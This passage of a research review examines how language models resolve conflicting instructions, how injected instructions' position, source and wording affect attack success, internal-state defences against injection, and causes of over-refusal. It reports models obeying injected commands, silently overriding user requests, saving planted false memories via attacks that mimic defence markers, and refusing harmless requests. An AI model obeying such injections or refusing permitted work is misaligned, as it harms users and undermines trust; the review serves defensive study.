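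Reasoning helped much more when the prompt specified which instruction took priority. Laddha and colleagues gave each of two instructions a priority number from 1 to 6 and stated in the system message that the lower number wins. Reasoning raised the share of decided replies that followed this rule in nine of the 12 Qwen models. Qwen3.5-122B improved from 76% to 95%, and in one of its reasoning traces it compares the two numbers before applying the rule. A reasoning model can work out what a stated priority implies, but without one it still has to infer what the order and the chat roles mean, which may be why reasoning pushed the two Qwen families in different directions.

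How the prompt states the priority also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added a general reminder of the hierarchy to the system message, scores barely changed. Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow the first if they conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B's obedience rose from 14% to 76%. Such labels are practical only when the developer knows in advance which instructions will conflict.

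Even explicit numbers were not fully reliable. When all usable replies are counted, the data rule out a 95% success rate in every WhoWins configuration, even with only two priority levels. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but only 87.1% of usable ones, because some of its replies followed neither instruction. Those replies are failures for an application that needs the higher-priority action to happen.

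### Conflicts that the reply does not mention

A model could avoid much of the harm by saying that two instructions conflict. In WhoWins, between 0.14% and 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed phrases in the answers but not in the reasoning, so they may have missed unusual wording. Still, a user who asked for kebab-case and got snake_case would almost never learn from the reply that a saved note had overridden the request.

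Geng and colleagues found more variation in how often models mentioned the conflict, from 0.1% of replies in Qwen2.5-7B to 20.3% in Llama-3.1-70B. Mentioning it did not guarantee that a model followed the system rule. When Llama-3.1-70B mentioned a conflict, it obeyed the system rule alone 31% of the time and the user's rule alone 38% of the time. When GPT-4o mentioned one, it almost never followed the user's rule alone, but about half of its replies satisfied neither rule.

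A model may detect a conflict between two instructions without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small to mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas to adopt. When asked directly, the models often recognised that the personas were incompatible, but they rarely said so while doing the task.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. They trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at the last prompt token, after it had processed both instructions but before it had written anything. The classifier predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it.

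The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden states at layer 12. They made the vector by averaging four classifiers, one for each of four conflicts. On those conflicts, adding it raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. A different vector, which best separated the two outcomes, raised the share to only 16%, so a pattern that predicts the model's choice well may have little effect on it.

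## Injected instructions at different places in a document

The instructions in WhoWins all came from sources with some authority. An injected instruction has none, so a model should ignore it wherever it appears on a web page. In practice, its position can matter. In tests from 2023, injected text affected weaker models most when it came at the end.

If models commit early to an interpretation, an injected instruction should work best near the start of a document, because the model processes it before the text that would reveal it as out of place. Recency, the tendency to favour whatever came last, would instead make injections most effective near the end.

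Since 2023, some models have become hard to hijack from any position. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents with fixed injection texts and counted only the attempts in which the agent had read the injection. The injections' success rate never exceeded 0.6% for GPT-5.6 or 2.6% for Claude Opus 5 across coding, office workflows and general tool use. The older GPT-4o, tested only on tool use, followed the injection 43.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than GPT-4o but followed it in 67.0% of coding attempts.

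When GPT-5.4 didn't follow an injected instruction in the tool-use tasks, it ignored the text without mentioning it 66.8% of the time and openly rejected it in the other cases. A defender therefore can't rely on the model's replies to flag the places where injections work, and has to test for them.

### Early steps and late fields

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that injections had an advantage at both early and late positions in the same set of experiments. They generated 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments, averaging about 16 steps per task. In one experiment, they put the injection at the earliest point the agent would reach, the second earliest or a random one, and found that the earliest was the most vulnerable.

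Another experiment varied the injection's position within a single tool result, which contains several text fields, such as a title and a comment. The injection worked best in the last field, even though the agents were most vulnerable early in the task.

Guo and colleagues also found the end of a text most vulnerable, though the size of the effect varied a lot:

| Kind of task | Model | Injection at the start | In the middle | At the end |
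|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflows | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

The study calls injections at the end "consistently more effective", but in coding they beat those at the start by only 0.4 points. The only large gap comes from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, which fits the 2023 result. GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of injections in the tool-use tasks, so position could hardly have made a difference there.

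### A defence that worked only at the edges

The largest position effect in these studies favours neither the start nor the end of the document. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store facts about a user for later conversations. The injected text is meant to make the assistant save a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand of flour. Once saved, the false fact can influence conversations that don't include the original document.

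To test the effect of position, the researchers used a defence that puts markers around a document and reminds the assistant not to save anything from the marked text. The attack was adapted to this defence and imitated its markers. The researchers put it at five places in 100 documents and measured how often the assistant saved the false fact. Some of these facts concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, and others were meant to change how the assistant uses tools later.

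| Place of the injection | Kimi-K2.6, preferences | Kimi-K2.6, tool use | GPT-5.5, preferences | GPT-5.5, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 6% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| A quarter of the way in | 61% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Halfway | 58% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 53% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| After the document | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Neither early commitment nor recency predicts this pattern for Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model. The imitation markers are a more likely cause because, as Pulipaka and colleagues explain, they make it unclear whether the injected text is inside or outside the protected document. A false boundary may be more convincing in the middle of a document than next to the real one. Testing the same five places without the defence would show whether this explanation is right.

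The result also shows that testing injections at only one position can make a defence look more effective than it is. In the paper's main experiments, the injection always came directly after the document. Kimi saved false preferences in 95.0% of cases without the defence, and the adapted attack succeeded in only 3.2% with it. When the injection was inside the document, the attack's success rate against the defence reached 61%.

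A separate comparison by Pulipaka and colleagues, apparently without this defence, weakly supports a recency effect. They put the injected instruction either at the end of the document or at a random place in it, and tested six smaller open models. The attack succeeded in 35% of 750 attempts at the end and 32% at a random place. Four models were more vulnerable at the end, one was less vulnerable, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b never saved the false fact.

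### Why the studies disagree

"Early" and "late" mean different things in these experiments, and moving the injection often changed something else too:

| Experiment | What the researchers moved | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, steps | the step at which the agent first reads the injection | the source of the text and the number of steps left |
| Mou and colleagues, fields | the field within one tool result | the kind of field |
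| Guo and colleagues, position | the place within one source | the distance from the agent's next action |
| Guo and colleagues, reading order | the order in which the agent reads four sources | the wording of the user's request |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | the place within or beside a document | the distance from the defence's real markers |

The type of source containing an injected instruction can matter far more than the instruction's position within it. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction to make a secret list of all files 86% of the time when the instruction appeared in a README, the file that introduces a software project. The rate was 61% in a to-do list, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. Averaged over seven harmful goals, injections in the README or to-do list succeeded 2.6 times as often as those in code or data files.

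People write instructions for developers in README files, so a model may have learned to follow them there. How well the request fits its source also seems to matter. An instruction to write a discriminatory selection function succeeded 10% of the time in code files but never in the README.

This makes the early-step result in ToolHazard harder to interpret, because the text an agent reads first usually comes from a different source than the text it reads later. The early source might be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to timing.

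Guo and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 read four workplace sources in all 24 possible orders, with the injection in one source at a time. Over 1,440 runs, the injection succeeded 6.8% of the time in the first source the agent read, 3.5% in the second, 5.4% in the third and 4.9% in the fourth. These rates show no steady trend, but with so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the first source runs from 4.4% to 10.4%, so the agent could still be more vulnerable to injections it reads early.

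Mou and colleagues judge an attack by the final state of the environment, so an agent that reads the injection at step 2 also has many more chances to act on it before the attack is judged than one that reads it near the end.

However, extra chances to go wrong can't explain everything. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, injections succeeded 23.8% of the time in tasks with one part and 10.7% of the time in tasks with four or five. An agent on a short task has fewer chances to go wrong, but it has also done less of the user's work when it reads the injection. Perhaps agents are harder to divert once they have established a course of action. A fair test of timing would have the agent read the same text in the same source at a later step, with the same number of steps remaining.

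Injections had stronger effects in late fields and at the ends of texts, which fits a recency effect. The early-step result fits early commitment, but only in the sense that an agent may start on a wrong course and continue. It is poor evidence about the causal mask, because the user's request normally comes before any tool result, so the model's states at the injected words can already draw on the request. None of these experiments varied the mask, either.

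The wording of an injection can also matter more than its position. When Pulipaka and colleagues changed only the style of the request, GPT-5.4's average rate ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%. A position effect measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict which places were vulnerable to injection, but its choices were not reliably better than ranking sources by past attack success.

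### Where a model recognises an injection

Placement studies measure a model's inputs and outputs. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the model's internal states instead. They looked for the layer at which those states distinguish an instruction from data, and the layer at which changing them changes the model's action.

For the first question, the researchers used commands such as "Calculate 24 plus 76". In some prompts the user wanted the command carried out, and in others it was part of a note to summarise. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two cases using the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

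A probe could score well just by relying on quotation marks, which often surround data. In the strictest test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and data after training. The probe still scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

In a separate and easier test on tool results, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B perfectly distinguished instructions from data as early as layer 4 of 28, even with a prompt template the probe had not been trained on. Telling trusted from untrusted text in stored memories was harder, and accuracy rose from 59% at layer 4 to 95% only at layer 24.

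To find out where such information affects an action, Yu and colleagues used activation patching on 100 pairs of requests. One request in each pair needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. They had already computed a direction $d$ of length one from the average difference between instructions and data in other prompts. They then replaced only the part of a state that lies along this direction:

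$$h'=h+dd^{\top}(h^{D}-h)$$

Here $h$ is the original state and $h^D$ is the state from the other request in the pair. The product $d^{\top}(h^D-h)$ measures how far apart the two states are along $d$, and multiplying by $d$ turns that distance into a change to the state. In a second version, they replaced everything except this part. The table gives the share of pairs in which Qwen-2.5-7B switched tools:

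| Layer | Only the part along $d$ | Everything else | The whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% | 100% |

The information can therefore be read many layers before changing it affects the choice of tool. This does not show that the model recognises an injection at layer 4 and decides to obey it at layer 18. Both requests in each pair are genuine instructions that need different tools, so if swapping states along $d$ switches the tool, $d$ must carry more than the difference between instructions and data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measures sensitivity along $d$, not the effect of an instruction's status alone.

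They also tested real attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted injections. They copied the layer-20 state at the last position from runs in which Qwen obeyed an injection into runs in which it had resisted. The model then obeyed 65.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% under three control interventions. Copying the state from resisting runs into runs in which the model had obeyed reduced obedience to 15.2%. Because these swaps replace the whole state, they locate the effect in the late layers but don't identify the information responsible.

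### Editing the injected words

Yu and colleagues then looked for the places in the text where an edit would stop an attack. They computed a new direction from the average difference between runs in which the model obeyed and runs in which it resisted. For each state that lay unusually far along this direction, they pushed it back. They tried the edit at different places in the same 96 attacks, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 22 in Llama:

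| Place of the edit | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last position before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The injected words | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Last token of the tool result | not reported | 44.8% |
| A random earlier token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

Editing the injected words worked about as well as editing the position that produces the action. As with "the deer" in a garden-path sentence, the output depends on states the model can't revise because of the causal mask. But here the model already had the user's request when it computed those states, so missing context is a less convincing explanation for the failure.

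A single edit stopped working in longer tasks when the researchers moved it from layer 20 to layer 24. For attacks at the first step, the move barely changed Qwen's rate, from 22.5% to 25.0%. For attacks at the third step or later, the rate rose from 38.6% to 84.1%. Over all 96 attacks, the rate at layer 24 was 54.2% with the single edit and 32.3% with an edit to the whole tool result. The injection's influence had probably already spread to several positions by that layer, so correcting one of them was not enough.

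These edits are more useful for studying injections than for blocking them. On 240 other Slack attacks, a direction computed from Slack runs lowered Qwen's rate from 34.6% to 21.2%, but the direction computed from the simple instruction-and-data prompts lowered it only to 33.8%. Against attacks designed to get around the edit, Llama's rate did not fall (26.3% before the edit and 27.4% after).

### Detecting an injection before the reply

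A detector can work by only reading the model's states, but its accuracy depends on where it reads them. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 at the last position before the action, 0.842 on the injected words, and 0.504 at a random token. The state at the last position can carry information from the user's request, so it is a good place to judge whether the user wanted a command carried out.

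An injection's position can also affect detection less than it affects the attack's success. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on documents with the injection at the end and tested them on documents with it at random places. The probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.005.

The researchers also had a separate model scan documents for injections placed at random positions. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, located the approximate start and end of the injected text in at least 95% of documents and raised no false alarms on clean ones. An application could then cut out that passage and keep the rest. However, the scanner was tested on a fixed set of 20 attack patterns, and an attacker who knew about it might evade it more often.

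Refusing every document with an injection would also prevent much harmless work, because many injections fail anyway. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore predict whether an injection is present and, separately, whether the model will follow it. Their method uses attention from the last token of the prompt, which the model computes before it writes a reply. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the attention step in parallel. For each head, the method calculates

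$$\rho=\frac{S_{\text{instruction}}}{S_{\text{instruction}}+S_{\text{data}}+\epsilon}$$

where $S_{\text{instruction}}$ is the head's total attention to the developer's instructions, $S_{\text{data}}$ is its total attention to the document, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instructions and 0.6 to the document, $\rho$ is about 0.33. If an injection draws another 0.2 from the instructions to the document, $\rho$ falls to about 0.11.

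One probe uses these ratios to detect an injection, and a second predicts whether it will succeed. BASIS refuses the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. On six open models, the first probe had an AUROC of 1.000. Predicting success is harder. In Qwen3-8B, the first probe relied on about 10 heads, while the second relied on 100 to 300 mostly different heads. Like Yu and colleagues' results, this suggests that recognising an injection and acting on it are separate processes in the model.

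The second probe avoids many unnecessary refusals. When Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of a text, 322 of 500 injections failed even with the weakest developer instructions. A detector that rejected every injection would have refused all 322, whereas BASIS refused about 40 of them. It let through 8 of the 178 attacks that would have succeeded without a defence. With the two strongest sets of instructions, no attack succeeded, and BASIS refused at most one of the 500 inputs.

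BASIS needs access to the model's attention, which users of commercial models don't have. Its ratio adds up attention over the whole document, so it doesn't assume an injection is in a particular place. But attention can depend on distance, so a defender should still test the detector with injections at the start, middle and end. An agent would also need a new prediction before each action, because an injection that fails at first stays in the context and could succeed later.

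### Removing the reasoning an injection has influenced

By the time a defence detects an injection, the agent may already have written a plan based on it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, designed a defence that removes both. It runs when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, and tests whether the action depends more on the user's request or on untrusted text. For any part $X$ of the context $C$ and a proposed action $Y$, it calculates

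$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

where $C\setminus X$ is the context with $X$ left out. A large value means that the action becomes much less likely without $X$.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a recipe page and the agent proposes to send an email. Say the email has a probability of 0.8 given the whole context, 0.7 without the user's request and 0.01 without the page. The request then scores $\log(0.8/0.7)\approx 0.13$ and the page scores $\log(0.8/0.01)\approx 4.4$, so the email depends almost entirely on the page.

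CausalArmor divides these scores by the length of the proposed output and flags a piece of untrusted text $S$ if

$$\Delta_S>\Delta_{\text{user}}-\tau$$

Raising the margin $\tau$ makes the defence stricter. A smaller model, such as Gemma-3-12B, scores all the shortened contexts in one batch to limit the delay. The test removes a whole tool result at a time, so it doesn't need to locate the injection within that result.

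When CausalArmor flags a piece of text, another model rewrites it without the suspected instruction. CausalArmor then replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after first reading that text with a neutral placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again. If only the flagged text were rewritten, a sentence such as "I should send the email next" could remain in the agent's earlier reasoning, and the agent might still act on it. Removing the reasoning is consistent with Ding's experiments, in which deletion worked better than correction.

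Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate close to zero on AgentDojo and on DoomArena, another set of agent tests. The agents were nearly as useful and as fast as without a defence. These results are for the complete system, in which removing the reasoning is one of several steps.

The researchers also derive a limit on the risk under two assumptions. Let $Y^*$ be the action the user wants and $Y$ any harmful action.

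1. Without the untrusted text, the model prefers $Y^*$ to $Y$ by at least $\beta$ in log-probability.
2. After cleaning, the untrusted text supports $Y^*$ more than $Y$, by at least $\gamma$.

Adding the two margins gives $\log P(Y)-\log P(Y^*)\le-(\beta+\gamma)$. Since $P(Y^*)$ cannot exceed one, each harmful action has a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. With $m$ possible harmful actions at each of $T$ steps, the total risk is at most

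$$T\,m\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

For 15 steps and 10 harmful actions, a combined margin of 10 limits the risk to about 0.7%. A combined margin of 5 gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The second assumption also requires the cleaning to have worked, so the formula can't prove that the cleaning will work against a new attack.

Repeated injections could undermine the test. If two pages contain the same command, removing either page leaves the command in the other, and the action may remain just as likely. Each page would then score close to zero. The user's request would probably score close to zero too, so a positive $\tau$ could still flag both pages. However, a strict margin also sends more harmless text for cleaning. The agent's reasoning can hide an injection in the same way if it repeats the command before the test runs.

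## Refusal decisions based on part of a request

A request can mislead a model even if nobody has planted a command in it. "How do I strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" opens like a question about violence but is about decorations. In a decoder-only model, the state at "strangle" is the same as it would be if the question were about a person, and a model that relied too heavily on that state would refuse. A model makes the opposite error when it answers a harmful request that looks harmless until near the end. Premature commitment could explain both errors, but so could training that links refusal to certain words, or text so unusual that refusal training never covered it.

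### An alarming verb before a harmless object

The Christmas lights question comes from a test of over-refusal that Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. They gave four models 340 harmless prompts of 12 types and judged the replies by hand. The table shows full and partial refusals for four of the types:

| Type of prompt | Clarifying words in the published example | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-Coder |
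|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless target (strangling Christmas lights) | after the alarming word | 0% | 4% | 40% | 8% |
| Figure of speech (destroying an inbox) | after | 4% | 4% | 48% | 12% |
| Role play (a mage asking about magic) | before | 0% | 9% | 57% | 43% |
| Translating an alarming sentence | before | 3% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

All four models read from left to right, yet their refusal rates for the first type range from 0% to 40%, so the causal mask doesn't force a model to refuse. The rates also don't follow the position of the clarifying words, since Qwen2-VL refused most often in role play, where the fictional setting comes first. But the types differ in much more than word order, and each has only 25 or 35 prompts.

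DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 refused the fewest harmless prompts, but they also refused fewer harmful ones (81% and 84%, against 91% for Qwen2-VL). Their low refusal rates on harmless prompts may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer rather than better understanding.

### Which words tip the decision

To find out which words cause over-refusal, *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) first built a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote and combined requests and checked that they were still harmless, and the search kept those most likely to produce a confident refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, which guided the search, refused 65% of the resulting 582 requests. Claude 3.5 refused 74% and Mistral-7B refused 12%.

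The researchers then used gradients to measure how strongly Llama's refusal depended on each word. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. One request was for "a recipe for a dangerous cake" to serve at a party, one that would "explode with flavor". "Dangerous" and "explode" had most of the influence on the refusal. When the researchers changed these words to "bold" and "burst", the model answered, and "recipe" and "cake" gained influence. Likewise, the model refused to say how to "bomb the test at school" but answered when "bomb" was replaced with "fail".

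Wu and colleagues conclude that the model takes a shortcut from sensitive words to refusal and neglects the context. The cake example also suggests that left-to-right reading isn't the main problem, because "recipe" comes before "dangerous" and the model already had a strong clue when it reached the alarming word. However, these are a few selected examples, and the model had been instructed to refuse unsafe requests.

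Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of single words on a larger scale, using eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In harmless prompts that a model refused, they replaced one influential word with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Individual words therefore matter, but even the largest drop left many refusals that one word can't explain.

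The same sensitivity weakens protection against harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues softened the wording of such requests without changing their substance, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points. The replies became only slightly more harmful, by at most 0.04 on the study's classifier.

### Harmless wording that training links to refusal

Models can also learn to refuse wording that isn't alarming. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but those requests also contain ordinary phrases such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless cues refusal triggers. The researchers extracted them by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. One of the resulting texts was a request for how to open an office filing cabinet and take out documents "legally and securely".

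They then trained models to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where the first term rewards refusing harmful requests, the second rewards answering harmless ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. They started with a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless triggers. After training on harmful requests alone ($\alpha=1$), it refused all of them. With $\alpha=0.2$ it refused 71% of the triggers, but only 45% of loose paraphrases such as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment." Refusal therefore depended partly on how closely a harmless request resembled the harmful training data.

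The choice of harmless examples had a large effect. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 96% of the problems in a school maths test. A maths problem has no alarming opening for a later word to correct, so a wrong first reading can't explain these refusals. When they instead used 248 harmless requests made from the triggers, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems, and refusals on a harder set of harmless prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. Protection weakened somewhat, with attack success on one benchmark rising from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training.

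Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The original model refused 11% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful requests alone raised the rate to 47%, but adding 3,000 harmless requests with good answers lowered it to 6%. In both studies, training changed over-refusal greatly even though the models still read from left to right.

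### Actual harm against alarming words

Alarming words and actual harm usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them a model responds to. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) separated them in a preregistered test, fixing the word list and labels before looking at any results. The paper is mainly about attacks that force the first words of an answer, but this test used ordinary requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B received four groups of 120 prompts each. A probe also scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 1, based on the hidden state at the last prompt token.

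| Request | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.035 |

Kwon summarised the results with a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability of refusal, $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and $S$ is 1 for one with alarming words, the fitted model is

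$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+5.12\,H+2.20\,S$$

where $b$ is a constant. Actual harm therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{5.12}\approx 167$, and alarming words multiply them by $e^{2.20}\approx 9$.

Neither number is precise. The model refused every harmful request, so the data show only that the first coefficient is large, and its exact value depends on the fitting method. Kwon points out that the second is an upper limit, because the harmless requests with alarming words came from XSTest and those without came from a set of general instructions. Part of the gap may reflect other differences in style between the two datasets.

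A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, refuses less often, so alarming words can have a visible effect on how many harmful requests it refuses. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words. In both models, harm mattered more, and alarming words mainly caused extra refusals of harmless requests. Both models are very small, however, and the relative effects may differ in larger ones.

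Qwen refused most of the harmless requests that contained alarming words, even though their average harm score was only 0.225. It may have represented many of them as harmless and refused anyway. But the probe that produced these scores was trained on one style of harmful prompt, and it gave harmful prompts worded differently an average of 0.49, so a low score isn't firm evidence that Qwen represented a request as harmless.

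### Where the refusal takes shape

If a model refused because of "strangle" alone, the decision should already be present at that word. Research on refusal mostly finds it at the end of the prompt, where the model can draw on the whole request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates the chance of refusal by summing the probabilities, at the last position, of tokens that usually begin a refusal. *COSMIC* (2025) looks for refusal in what it calls post-instruction tokens, the markers that close the user's message and open the assistant's reply.

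Zhao (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports that models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. Each has its own direction in the hidden states. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing how harmful the model judges the instruction to be. According to Zhao, a model can therefore judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it, which would fit the low harm scores in Kwon's test.

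Kwon at first also concluded that refusal uses a separate feature from harm, but withdrew the claim after the four-group test because over-refusals had exaggerated the difference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a problem with measuring harm at the end of an instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the reading could be explained by which token came last. In that study's data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the reading may have reflected little more than final punctuation.

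Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing prompts that differed only in one added word, such as "bomb" or "garden". At the added word, the difference in states was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal (correlation of about 0.2). At the last two tokens before the reply, different alarming words had a shared effect on the states, and the size of this effect predicted the change in refusal much better (0.65).

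They also tested whether this common effect causes refusals. When they reversed it in prompts with an added alarming word, between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals disappeared, depending on the model. Adding it to the original prompts caused new refusals. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing.

The model thus decides whether to refuse at a position where "Christmas lights" is already available. The mask doesn't hide that clarifying object, but an early word can still have too much influence. The outcome depends on how much weight the model gives to each.

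### Why "not" can have too little effect

Asking which cleaning products one should not mix is a safety question, but without the "not" it could be a request for something dangerous. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how six open models handle the word, using 648 pairs of openings such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time without "not", but only 45% to 58% with it.

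But the models had not ignored the word. Let $\Delta(P)$ be how much higher a model scores "mammal" than "frog" after opening $P$. The model is correct on the negated opening $P_-$ if $\Delta(P_-)>0$. It is sensitive to negation if adding "not" moves the scores in the right direction, so that

$$\Delta(P_-)>\Delta(P_+)$$

where $P_+$ is the opening without "not". If $\Delta$ rises from −4 to −1, the model is sensitive but still answers "frog". In all six models, at least 95% of the pairs passed this test.

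Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog". They stopped the last position from attending to any token except itself and the first one, starting at a chosen layer. This blocked the shortcut, but information about "not" had already reached the last position through lower layers.

| Model | Sensitive to "not" | Correct with "not" | Correct after blocking late attention |
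|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.4% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 97.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The researchers report results from the best layer for each model, so these gains are somewhat overstated. Still, the models contain parts that process negation correctly and other parts that override them. In OLMo-2, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, accuracy with "not" fell sharply early in training and then recovered, which suggests that the shortcut comes from ordinary training on text.

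The model first attaches "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. Around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, attention carries the combined meaning to the last position. There it promotes words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", and to a lesser extent suppresses words related to the phrase being negated.

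This route depends on word order. In "Amphibians are what this animal is not", the state of "amphibians" can't encode the "not" because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. A later token would have to combine the two. Zhou and colleagues tested only sentences in which "not" comes first, so the errors they found occurred in the easier order. Moving a "not" earlier therefore wouldn't necessarily make a model process it correctly.

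Newer commercial models make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after checking that the model could answer the normal version. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%, and the six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. However, the questions are strange, and a person might also reply "Madrid", assuming the "not" was a slip.

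In the four open models they examined, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a likely alternative, such as "Paris". If the weakening is too slight, the model still answers "Madrid". Most of the effect reaches the last position indirectly, through other words, especially "the capital of", which can draw on "not" because they come after it. A late "not" would have fewer words after it to carry its effect, which could weaken it. Yoon and colleagues didn't test this either, and neither study measured refusals.

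### Moving the same qualifier

None of these experiments compares the same qualifier before and after an alarming word. The closest test, by Zhang and colleagues, varies the position of an alarming word instead. They inserted an unrelated alarming word into 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused only some of the time. Refusals rose by 32 points with the word at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. If the first words determined the decision, a word at the end should have had much less effect than one at the start. But an unrelated word doesn't clarify anything, so the result can't show whether a late explanation works as well as an early one.

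A direct test could use the same two sentences in both orders:

- "It's a frozen program. How do I kill it?"
- "How do I kill it? It's a frozen program."

Comparing their refusal rates would not be enough, because a model might respond differently whenever a request ends in a statement. The experiment would also need a sentence that clarifies nothing, such as "It's a rainy afternoon", in the same two places. With $R$ as the refusal rate, the cost of putting the explanation late is

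$$D=\left(R^{\text{late}}_{\text{program}}-R^{\text{early}}_{\text{program}}\right)-\left(R^{\text{late}}_{\text{afternoon}}-R^{\text{early}}_{\text{afternoon}}\right)$$

If the rates were 30% and 10% for the program sentence and 45% and 40% for the afternoon sentence, $D$ would be 15 points. Replacing "kill" with "close" would show how much of $D$ depends on the alarming verb.

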